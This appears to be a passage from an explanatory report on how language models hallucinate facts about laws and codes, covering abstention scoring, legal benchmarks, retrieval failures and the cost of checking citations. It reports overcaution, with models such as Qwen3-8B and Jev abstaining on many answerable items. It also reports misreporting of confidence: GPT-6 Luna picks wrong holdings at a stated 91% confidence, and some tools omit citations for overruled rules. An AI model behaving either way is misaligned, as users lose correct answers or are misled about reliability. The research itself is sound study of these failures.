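A model can also decline to answer. If the first model declined the 40 doubtful questions, 5% of its answers would be wrong instead of 19%, but the planner would lose 24 correct answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

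### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues, who argue that ordinary grading rewards guessing, propose a rule that makes this trade explicit. The test tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

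*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold.

For *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or nine points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. At 90% the expected score is exactly zero, and at 60% it is −3. In the parking example, the first model would score 57 − 27 = 30 by answering only the 60 questions it was confident about, and 81 − 171 = −90 by answering all 100. (The paper gives a penalty of two points for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives three.)

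Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, *t*, because without it a model's instructions don't specify how cautious its answers should be. An examiner could then vary the threshold and check whether the model's answers change accordingly. At *t* = 0.9, more than 90% of the answers it gives should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it.

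### Results on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The instructions don't mention the penalty, only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so a model that waits until it is 90% sure will miss points by being too careful. In the 2025 results, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

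The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with those from 2025. For the models that lead on the combined score and on accuracy, the table combines the results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with figures calculated from them, marked "about":

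| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, of all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Wrong, of answers given | about 7% | about 24% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | about 17 | about −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but a user who can't check the answers would be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon. The last row is a little unfair to both models, because neither was told that a wrong answer might lose nine points. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on the combined score, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

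Newer models don't always abstain more. In September 2026, before the current version came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5. The newer model's accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4%, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones. These cancel out when each wrong answer loses one point, so the two models had the same combined score. If each wrong answer lost nine points, the newer model would have scored clearly worse.

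The best model also depends on the field. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model in law and Grok 4 in health, though newer models have since replaced both. The law questions can ask for particular sections, and the grader must accept only the exact section number. But if a model says that it doesn't know and offers two possible names, the grader counts this as an abstention, even if one of the names is wrong.

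### When the right answer is not on the list

Lawyers often have to judge whether any of the cases they have found supports a point. *Commit or Abstain?*, by M. Mikail Demir of the University at Albany, tests whether models can detect when none does. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions in which the court cites an earlier case and states its holding in parentheses. The test hides the holding, and the model must pick it from five options with similar wording.

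Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. In one of these items, a court cites *In re Bernal* while refusing to create a remedy just because it looks fairer in hindsight. All six chatbot-style models that Demir tested chose the substitute, a holding about claims and remedies that come too late.

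He also tested four decision models. These are built on language models, but instead of writing text they return a probability for each option on a list. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and trains it to make these probabilities match actual outcomes. The table shows some of the results:

| | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Overall accuracy |
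|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also abstained on more than a quarter of the items that had a correct holding. Much of its advantage comes from abstaining more often, rather than from better judging when to abstain. Users of a decision model can adjust how often it abstains by choosing how high the probability of "none" must be before it does so. Demir used this threshold to compare the models at the same rate of wrong abstention. When pplx-decider was set to match Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, it recognised 57.7% of the items with no correct holding,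 compared with Gemini's 62.2%. Gemini also did better than the other three decision models at that rate.

The high rates for the chatbot-style models may not apply to the strongest models at full reasoning effort. Demir tested mostly small, cheap models at the lowest reasoning setting above none. They had to reply with a single letter when asked which statement the court gave, which implies that the right one is on the list. More reasoning may not help, though. The paper cites results from AbstentionBench, a test across twenty datasets, showing that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

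A model can apparently remember a good deal of case law and still choose a wrong holding when the right one is missing, so ignorance of the cases doesn't fully explain the errors either. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding for 74.4% of a sample of 406 items when it saw only the citation and the options, not the passage. Blind guessing would have scored 20%.

#### Stated confidence

In a 1,000-item pilot, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and its confidence in that answer. When no holding was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. All of these picks were wrong, whereas a lawyer who took the 91% literally would expect about one in eleven to be wrong.

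The stated confidence was still somewhat informative. When Demir discarded answers given with less than 90% confidence, wrong picks fell to about the same level as when he let a decision model veto answers. So a badly calibrated model can still help users find doubtful answers, provided that someone first works out a suitable cut-off on questions with known answers. A lawyer who only asks a chatbot how sure it is has no such cut-off.

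#### Requiring two models to agree

Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option. On the 3,720 items he used for this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. But the share of items that went to a person even though the correct holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

The share of correct results barely changed, at 78.0% compared with 78.5%, partly because of how Demir counted them. If no holding was correct and the two models disagreed, the item went to a person and counted as a correct result, so the person had to review more than 12.7% of items. In the remaining 9.4%, both models chose the same wrong holding, so agreement between two models does not prove that the holding is correct.

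Stricter combinations can remove most of the remaining errors. Treating a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary check corresponds to a threshold of about 91%. At that threshold, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less. Demir chose the factor of ten for illustration, since nobody seems to have measured it for legal research.

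#### Medical questions and other tests

The same problem appears in medicine, though the figures are less informative. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a 2026 comparison of decision models and chatbots on medical questions, in which most models struggled to recognise that the correct answer was missing. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the abstention rate of one medium-sized model, Qwen3-14B, ranged from 1.3% to 32.1% across versions of a medical test. This suggests that abstention depends heavily on how a question is set up. A doctor can't assume that a model that declines some exam questions will also decline when it should in a clinic.

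Models of similar size also differ widely in how often they abstain. *Know2Guess* (2026) mixes questions that a model should be able to answer with questions on which it should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained on all the questions where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have been able to answer. Llama-3-8B, with about as many weights, abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. Qwen3.5-9B came closer to a useful balance, abstaining on 92% of the questions where it should have and 6% of those it should have been able to answer.

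Qwen3-8B was overcautious in Demir's test too, where it rejected 58.1% of the items that had a correct holding. After he trained it on the correct answers to 10,000 similar items, that figure fell to 7.2%, but its rate of wrong picks rose from 21.8% to 38.1%. Developers can evidently train a model to abstain more or less often. Training it to abstain on the right questions is harder, but Demir's training partly achieved this, because the model's probabilities became much better at separating items with a correct holding from items without one.

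All multiple-choice tests of this kind are limited because a model given five holdings can compare each with the passage and reject those that don't fit. When a planner asks for a town's parking standard, the model has no options to compare, so it has to judge its own memory.

### Asking the same question several times

One way to test a model's memory is to ask it the same question several times. A model that is guessing may give a different plausible answer each time. Curran and colleagues therefore asked each model each of their everyday legal questions ten times. They took the most frequent response, counted how many times out of ten it appeared, and then had lawyers check it.

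Responses that appeared more often were less likely to contain hallucinations. Across the three models, the rank correlation between frequency and hallucination rate was −0.89 for all hallucinations and −0.94 for major ones (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60 and −0.62.

These correlations make the method look more precise than it is. They appear to be based on the average hallucination rates of at most ten groups, one for each frequency, rather than on 900 individual answers. Averaging removes most of the variation between answers, so many of the most consistent responses could be wrong even with a correlation of −0.89 across groups. The researchers also counted two responses as the same only if they matched word for word, so a model that stated the right rule in ten different ways would have looked as uncertain as one that gave ten different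 rules.

A more basic problem is that repeating a question measures how strongly a model favours an answer, not whether the answer is true. Suppose a model gives the wrong deadline of 30 days a probability of 98%. Ten independent attempts will all produce 30 days about 82% of the time, and the user will then see no warning. If the model instead gives the correct deadline of 21 days a probability of 60%, all ten attempts will agree less than 1% of the time, and the user may distrust the model even though its most frequent answer is right.

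Outdated rules and rules from other places are likely to cause this kind of consistent error, because the wrong rule may appear many times in the model's training data. In Feng's Medicaid test, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes gave an earlier year's limit in both of its answers, and the agreement would have reassured a user who asked twice. Repeating a question should work better for catching invented details, such as a made-up volume number, because the model is not strongly inclined towards any one answer.

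### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of uncertainty in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. According to Kalai and colleagues, earlier research found that activations help predict whether a model's answer will be accurate. Such a signal could warn a user even when the model's wording sounds certain.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes one such signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now obsolete. The signal involves features, which are patterns of activation that respond to a particular idea. One group of features leads the model to say that it can't answer, and these are active by default when someone asks a question. When the question contains a familiar name, other features respond to the name and suppress them.

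The model therefore answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. To check that the features caused this behaviour, the researchers activated those for known answers while the model processed the question about Batkin, and the model then replied that he plays chess.

The signal can be wrong because a name may be familiar when the requested fact is not. When the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher it had evidently learned about, it gave a famous paper that he didn't write. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model couldn't recall his papers.

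If the same mechanism operates for laws, it would help explain why models invent details of real statutes more readily than they admit ignorance. A model can recognize the California Civil Code as easily as a famous name without remembering the right subdivision of Section 1950.5. It might therefore refuse a question about an obscure town more readily than one about an obscure paragraph of a famous act. This is a conjecture, since the Anthropic experiments didn't involve statutes, but researchers could test it by asking models about obscure provisions in famous and little-known acts.

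Decision models can also be confident without good reason. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an audit in which Jev's confidence could stay high even when the input contained nothing relevant to the answer.

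## Giving the model the text of the rule

A model that can't recall a parking standard may still answer correctly if it is given the page of the zoning code that contains the standard. When Liang and colleagues supplied the contents of tables from Chinese building codes, the models' mean score rose from 45.3% to 98.9%. But they supplied exactly the right text, while in ordinary use software has to find that text among thousands or millions of passages, and the model has to read it correctly.

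### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval systems differ in detail, but most of them work in five steps:

1. Collection: developers gather documents, and software splits them into passages.
2. Query: software turns the user's question into one or more searches.
3. Ranking: software scores the passages against the query and keeps the best few.
4. Reading: the model receives those passages along with the question.
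5. Answer: the model writes a reply and cites its sources.

The collection may lack the rule, contain an old version of it or include false text. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his order punishing the lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, both added the full text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within a few days.

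Queries can retrieve the wrong documents because people describe facts, while rules use legal concepts. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked a commercial tool whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depends on negligence law, but the tool retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

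Ranking often relies on keywords. One classic method, described by Aqib, Hamza and colleagues (2025) in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering*, gives a passage the score

Σ (*f*/*T*) × log(*N*/(*n* + 1))

The sum runs over the words that the query and the passage share. *f* is how often the word occurs in the passage, *T* is the passage's length in words, *N* is the number of passages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Suppose a building code has 1,000 passages, of which 600 contain "building" and four contain "windowless". The logarithm is about 0.5 for "building" and 5.3 for "windowless", so the rare word counts about ten times as much.

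Other systems convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when the meanings are similar. This can find a relevant passage that shares no words with the query, but it can also return an irrelevant one with similar wording. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, one tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Neither method, by itself, accounts for whether a rule is in force or where it applies.

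The model can also misread the right passage. One tool answered that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game Second Life, but the passage describes an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

Finally, the model may add claims from its own weights or leave out a source that the reader would need to spot an error. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the text and omits any case that Westlaw flags as no longer good law. If so, the claims most likely to be false are the hardest to check, because their citations are missing.

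If the search finds the right text with probability *r*, and the model is right with probability *a* when it has the text and *b* when it doesn't, an estimate of overall accuracy is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*. With the building-code figures, a search that finds the right table half the time would give 0.5 × 98.9 + 0.5 × 45.3, or about 72%. The true figure could be lower, because an irrelevant passage may mislead a model that would otherwise have guessed correctly.

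### The Stanford test of commercial legal tools

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested such claims with 202 questions. They preregistered the questions, filing them publicly before the test so that they could not choose them according to the results.

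Eighty questions covered general legal research, including bar exam problems, and 70 covered law that varies by place or has changed. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and answers without citations as incomplete.

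| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that it matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly by giving few complete answers. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include an error. With 202 questions, each hallucination rate has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points.

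Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the lists of documents that the tools had retrieved, and identified likely causes for the hallucinations. Many had more than one:

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
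| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant documents and then misread them. In one answer, it gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. Ask Practical Law AI applied the "undue burden" test to abortion laws, although all three articles it cited discuss the 2022 decision that abolished the test.

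The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it had no documents. That comparison probably overstates their advantage, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The researchers also chose difficult questions and don't present 17% to 33% as the error rate in everyday legal work, but those rates do show that the advertising was wrong.

Magesh and colleagues reported the same range in the 2025 journal version, but they had tested the tools as they were in spring 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that Lexis has since released Protégé, in January 2025, and Westlaw a new CoCounsel, in August 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on either. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after the August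 release. Such errors therefore still happen, but a single brief is not enough to estimate how often.

A newer model doesn't necessarily bring the share of answers that contain a hallucination close to zero. In the test by Das and colleagues, about a fifth of GPT-5's answers on the GDPR contained one, though their ordinary way of counting hallucinations is stricter than the Stanford one.

### A comparison with lawyers

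*VLAIR* (2025), a study by the testing company Vals AI, used about 200 American legal research questions that law firms had written, along with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI gave the questions to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT, which could search the web. Lawyers at an American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

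According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the lawyers scored 71% for accuracy, ChatGPT 80% and the legal products 79% to 81%. The legal products averaged 76% for the quality of their sources, and ChatGPT scored 70%. Retrieval from a specialised database seems to have improved the citations more than the answers.

These percentages reflect points awarded by graders, not the share of answers that were correct. Graders gave up to three points for accuracy and deducted some for omissions, so a short answer could lose points without containing anything false. The lawyers wrote shorter answers than the AI products but received fewer zeros, the score for a wrong or missing answer. A few of the products' zeros came from technical failures. Even so, a client might prefer the lawyers' incomplete answers to a more thorough set with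 more zeros.

The report's claim about winning margins also needs some caution. It states that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and lost by an average of nine where the lawyers won. Those figures would put the products 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but they led by only five to nine points, so the margins must use some other measure.

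The questions also specified which law to search, such as federal case law, which removed one common source of error. The largest publishers are missing from the results. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that vLex withdrew before publication, which the rules allowed. The Vals report therefore can't show whether the tools from the Stanford test have improved.

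### Finding the provisions and applying them

Zubaer and colleagues used their 81 German exam cases to measure searching and legal writing separately. The reference solutions cite about 52 provisions each, so the researchers could count how many of these a search found. They tested seven open-weight models and had three AI models grade the resulting essays to see whether searching improved them.

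The collection limited what any search could find. State law made up 38.7% of the provisions that the solutions cite, and a collection of 106,354 federal provisions contained none of it. Even a perfect search of that collection would have found only 54.2% of the cited provisions. Adding 7,008 articles of Bavarian law raised the limit to 91.3%. But an ordinary search that returned ten passages found only 3.5% of the cited provisions, up from 2.3% before the addition, although ten passages could have covered at most about 19%.

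The table shows results for the larger collection. Changes are in points out of 100, compared with essays that the same models wrote without legal texts:

| What the models received | Share of cited provisions supplied | Change in essay score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passages from an ordinary search | 3.5% | −2.5 to +1.3 |
| Fifty passages from the most successful search | 23.9% | −0.7 to +4.1 |
| The provisions cited in the solution | 91.3% | +2.2 to +5.9 |
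| Only the names of those provisions (three models) | none of the text | −0.2 to +0.6 |

None of the eight search methods raised any model's score by more than 4.1 points, and three of the seven models made no significant gain with any method. Supplying the provisions cited in the solution helped all seven models a little. This gain disappeared when the models were given only the names of the provisions, even though the names strongly hint at which issues to discuss, so the models evidently used the text itself.

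The experiment also suggests that statutes are hard to search because the legal concepts a case typically raises appear in only 0.39% of the statute passages, compared with 38.5% of court decisions. The most successful method therefore also searched headnotes, which are short summaries of decisions, and followed their references to statutes. Another method relied on a model's recall of the law. It prompted the model to name provisions likely to apply, then looked them up by number. This found 9.0% of the cited provisions, more than twice as many as the ordinary search, though it found fewer from state law.

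These models seem to have had more trouble applying the law than finding it. Even when given the right provisions, they cited at most 41% of those in the solution. But this experiment did not include Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash, by far the strongest models in the test without retrieval. They might gain less from the text because they already recite many provisions well, or more because they can use it better.

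The small gains are consistent with the large one on building codes. The building-code questions asked for one value in a table, so a model that had the table only needed to find the value. A legal opinion requires a writer to combine dozens of provisions and apply them to disputed facts. Retrieval should therefore help much more with a deadline or a parking standard than with a difficult case, as long as the search finds the right text.

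### Planning exams, building codes and medicine

Zheng and colleagues tested retrieval on China's planning exam with GPT-4o-mini. Their collection consisted of textbooks and earlier exam questions, not the regulations themselves. They also tried asking the model to reason step by step without any documents. The table gives scores out of 100. Two of the published scores for regulations, 48 for the raw text and 53 for reasoning with examples, don't match their own components, so the table uses recalculated ones:

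| | Principles | Professional knowledge | Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 33 | 37 | 37 |
| Retrieval from the raw text | 43 | 64 | 44 |
| Retrieval from the same material as questions and answers | 48 | 62 | 49 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with worked examples | 51 | 63 | 52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, without examples | 45 | 65 | 48 |

Reasoning helped about as much as retrieval did, which suggests that the model already knew more than its answers to the plain questions showed. There is therefore little evidence that the documents filled gaps in its memory. Retrieval helped least with regulations, which is unsurprising for a collection of textbooks. Some past questions may also closely resemble those in the test. An experiment with the actual laws and technical standards would be more informative.

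Aqib and colleagues compared six methods of searching the rules themselves, in this case Canada's National Building Code. They used 1,436 questions, each paired with a passage from the code. When only the top result was counted, Elasticsearch, a common keyword search program, scored highest at 0.845, and the weakest embedding method scored 0.81. These scores measure how closely the retrieved text resembles the right passage. A passage with similar wording but a different limit could therefore score well, so 0.845 doesn't mean that the search found the right passage 84.5% of the time.

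The questions probably favoured keyword search, because an AI model wrote them from the passages and likely reused their vocabulary. A builder may not use the code's terms, and might ask about a "wheelchair parking spot" instead. The researchers also told the model to avoid questions whose answers appear in tables. Codes often put exact limits in tables, and the models in the Chinese test recalled table content least well.

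In medicine too, errors remain when models have access to official documents. The models tested by Yock and colleagues could search the code books, but they scored no more than 0.35 out of 1 on rare diagnostic codes. In the test on European cardiology guidelines, an automatic checker accepted two claims that gave the wrong heart-rate threshold.

### Training the model on the rules instead

Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular field, could in principle make searching unnecessary, but the results are mixed. Training on planning textbooks and old exams barely changed the scores on regulations, while training on the complete list of diagnostic codes let even small models memorise nearly all of it.

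But such lists change. When the American authorities split the code for low back pain into three in 2021, a hospital with a retrieval system could have just replaced the old entry. The developers of a fine-tuned model would have had to retrain it and check that it no longer produced the old code. Retraining may not be enough, because in Wang and colleagues' experiment with fictional amendments, models that learned to recite the new articles hardly improved at applying them.

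Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, warn that fine-tuning can also encourage guessing, because it teaches a model always to answer, even when the question goes beyond what it knows. Their system converts Singapore's building regulations into outlines of computer programs. They added a second stage of training that rewards accurate outlines, which reduced the errors left by ordinary fine-tuning.

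Developers can combine fine-tuning with retrieval. Aqib and colleagues trained six models on 991 examples from the Canadian code and tested them on 445 others. Word overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.326 to 0.517 for Llama 3.1-8B, but only from 0.648 to 0.688 for the stronger Mistral Small. The models received the relevant passage in every case, and most reference answers were close copies of it. The training may therefore have taught them to quote the code's wording rather than to remember its rules.

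### Web search and the rules it doesn't reach

Chatbots that search the web can find a rule that changed after their training ended. In the Vals test, ChatGPT cited better sources than the legal products only in the category of questions that needed the latest information. One question asked which states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. Colorado's law had stopped applying on 1 July 2025, shortly before the test. No legal product found all the relevant states. ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose laws were still in force, but it cited only an article on the subject and not the laws themselves.

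Web search didn't always succeed. When asked for the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions, ChatGPT suggested checking official websites, although the government had published the figures months earlier. All the legal products answered correctly.

Search also doesn't ensure that a source supports the claim it accompanies. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, web access lowered the share of failed claims for Claude Opus 4.5 from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2 did no better with it than without. Newer models have overtaken both. No published test appears to measure how accurately the leading models of late 2026 state specific provisions when they can search the web. It is reasonable to expect improvement on well-known rules that are free to read online.

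Paywalled and local rules are harder to give the model. Standards organisations sell many of the technical standards that building codes refer to, and many American towns publish their ordinances on commercial websites that block automated visitors. If the software can't open the official text, the model may rely on a news article, an old copy or its own memory. In the Vals test, ChatGPT sometimes replied that it could not find a particular law or judgment, then answered from memory. The warning is useful, but the answer is no more reliable than closed-book recall.

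An old page can supply a repealed rule, while a collection of only current law lacks the earlier rules needed to answer a question about a contract signed in 2018. The German statute collection contains only current law, so its version of a provision may be later than the one a reference solution used. In the Thai test, current law lowered the models' scores where the substance of a rule had changed. A careful query therefore includes the date and place as well as the subject.

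A professional who already has the right text can skip the search. An architect can paste the relevant table from the code in force into the prompt, and the Chinese building-code results suggest that even older models will then usually pick out the right value. The architect still has to choose the correct edition and notice any exception made by another provision.

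## What it costs to check an answer

Anyone who can't give a model the right text beforehand has to check its answer afterwards, even if the error rate is fairly low. In the Princeton test of free ChatGPT models, GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its case citations, and the best release of GPT-4o invented 1.23%. If errors are independent, the chance that a GPT-5.1 brief with ten citations contains at least one invented case is 1 − (1 − 0.0657)^10, or about 49%. For that GPT-4o release, the chance is about 12%.

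But errors probably cluster, because a model writing about an obscure point of law may invent several cases in one brief and none in the next. GPT-5.1 would still average 0.66 invented cases per brief, but if every affected brief contained three, only about 22% of briefs would be affected. Clustering doesn't save the lawyer any work, because nobody knows in advance which briefs are affected. However, finding one invented case is a strong reason to doubt the other citations in the same brief.

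If errors are independent, a lawyer who spot-checks five of the ten citations still has a 29% chance of filing at least one invented case.

### Checking citations with software

Liu and colleagues at Princeton also tested whether AI models can do the checking. Their benchmark has 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 of them from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The team planted errors in half of those 1,000 excerpts. The other 300 are the statements of holdings from *Large Legal Fictions* that the team checked in Westlaw. Of the 4,499 citations in the benchmark, 1,107 contain an error.

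The best-performing models were GPT-5, which could search the web and the free database CourtListener, and Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in Anthropic's agent program Claude Code with similar tools. The table shows how many of the errors each one found:

| Error | How the team created it | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Cited a made-up series of law reports | 100% | 93.5% |
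| The name and number belong to different cases | Swapped in another real case's name or number | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint reference | Changed it to an earlier page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | Replaced a word or two with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misattribution | Changed the holding, or used a model's false one | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The scores for nonexistent cases may overstate performance. A citation to a nonexistent series of law reports is easy to reject, but chatbots often invent cases with plausible numbers in a real series, and those are harder to reject.

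Three measures summarise such a test. Recall, which here has nothing to do with memory, is the share of the actual errors that the software flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are actual errors. F1, the measure already used for diagnostic codes, is calculated from the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4%, a precision of 40.8% and an F1 of 55.0%. For every 100 errors in the excerpts, it caught about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. Claude caught only 63 but raised about 20 false alarms, which gave it a higher F1 of 68.8%. A lawyer who can dismiss a false alarm in a minute might still prefer GPT-5, while a court clerk who screens hundreds of filings might prefer Claude.

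False alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in most real drafts, because errors would be rarer than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations are wrong. When fewer citations are wrong, there are fewer real errors to flag and more correct citations to flag by mistake, so precision falls. If only 6.57% of citations were wrong and the models raised as many false alarms per correct citation as before, roughly one in eight of GPT-5's flags would be a real error, compared with two in five of Claude's.

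The checking also takes a lot of computing. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, where a step is one action, such as looking up a citation or searching the text of an opinion. With about 3.5 citations per excerpt, that is more than four steps per citation. At that rate, the longest brief the team collected, which has over 1,000 citations, would need more than 4,000 steps. GPT-5 reached the limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and this caused more than a third of the errors it missed. Many of its steps repeated searches that had already failed.

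### Sources behind a paywall

Wrong pinpoint references are hard to detect partly because the official page numbers of many decisions are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, which charge for access. About a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, so someone who relies on it can confirm that a case exists and still cite a rule that a later court has rejected.

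Gaps in the free database cause false alarms too. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup tool couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of these as errors, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude flagged 14. The stronger models tended to look elsewhere before deciding. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations in other ways, for example by finding another court document that cited the same case.

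According to Liu and colleagues, the US federal courts' records system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. These fees are hardest on people who represent themselves, because they often depend on a chatbot for drafting and can't afford the databases they would need to check its work. In Canada, by contrast, a non-profit organisation publishes judgments from all the country's courts for free on a website called CanLII. One tribunal there remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

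### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *H* the harm that a wrong answer would cause, *d* the chance that the check catches the error, and *c* the cost of the check. The check pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose a planner asks a chatbot for a neighbouring town's parking standard before an informal meeting. The stakes are low because a colleague will look up the official figure before anyone uses it. The answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, an error would waste ten minutes of the meeting, and a check would take five minutes and always catch it. Without a check, the expected loss is three minutes, less than the check would take, so the planner should skip the check.

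Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs ten minutes to check each citation in a court brief. Checking ten citations then costs $500. If the court finds an invented case, the lawyer loses $10,000 in fines and refunded fees (a made-up figure). Without checking, the expected loss is about $4,900 if the chance of at least one invented case is 49%, and about $1,200 if it is 12%. Checking is worthwhile in both cases. Checking would cost more than it saves only if the model invented fewer than about one citation in 200.

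The $10,000 doesn't include harm to other people. If the lawyer doesn't check, the opposing lawyers and the judge's staff have to search for the missing case, and the client may lose the argument. A lawyer who considers only their own losses will therefore check too little unless the penalties are high. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because courts have made failing to check more expensive than checking. Professional rules may also require a check even when it costs more than it saves.

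The weakest part of the calculation is usually *p*. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that lawyers lack the figures they need on how often a particular tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. He adds that existing studies don't grade severity, although Curran and colleagues did separate major hallucinations from minor ones. No study seems to have measured *d*, the chance of noticing an error.

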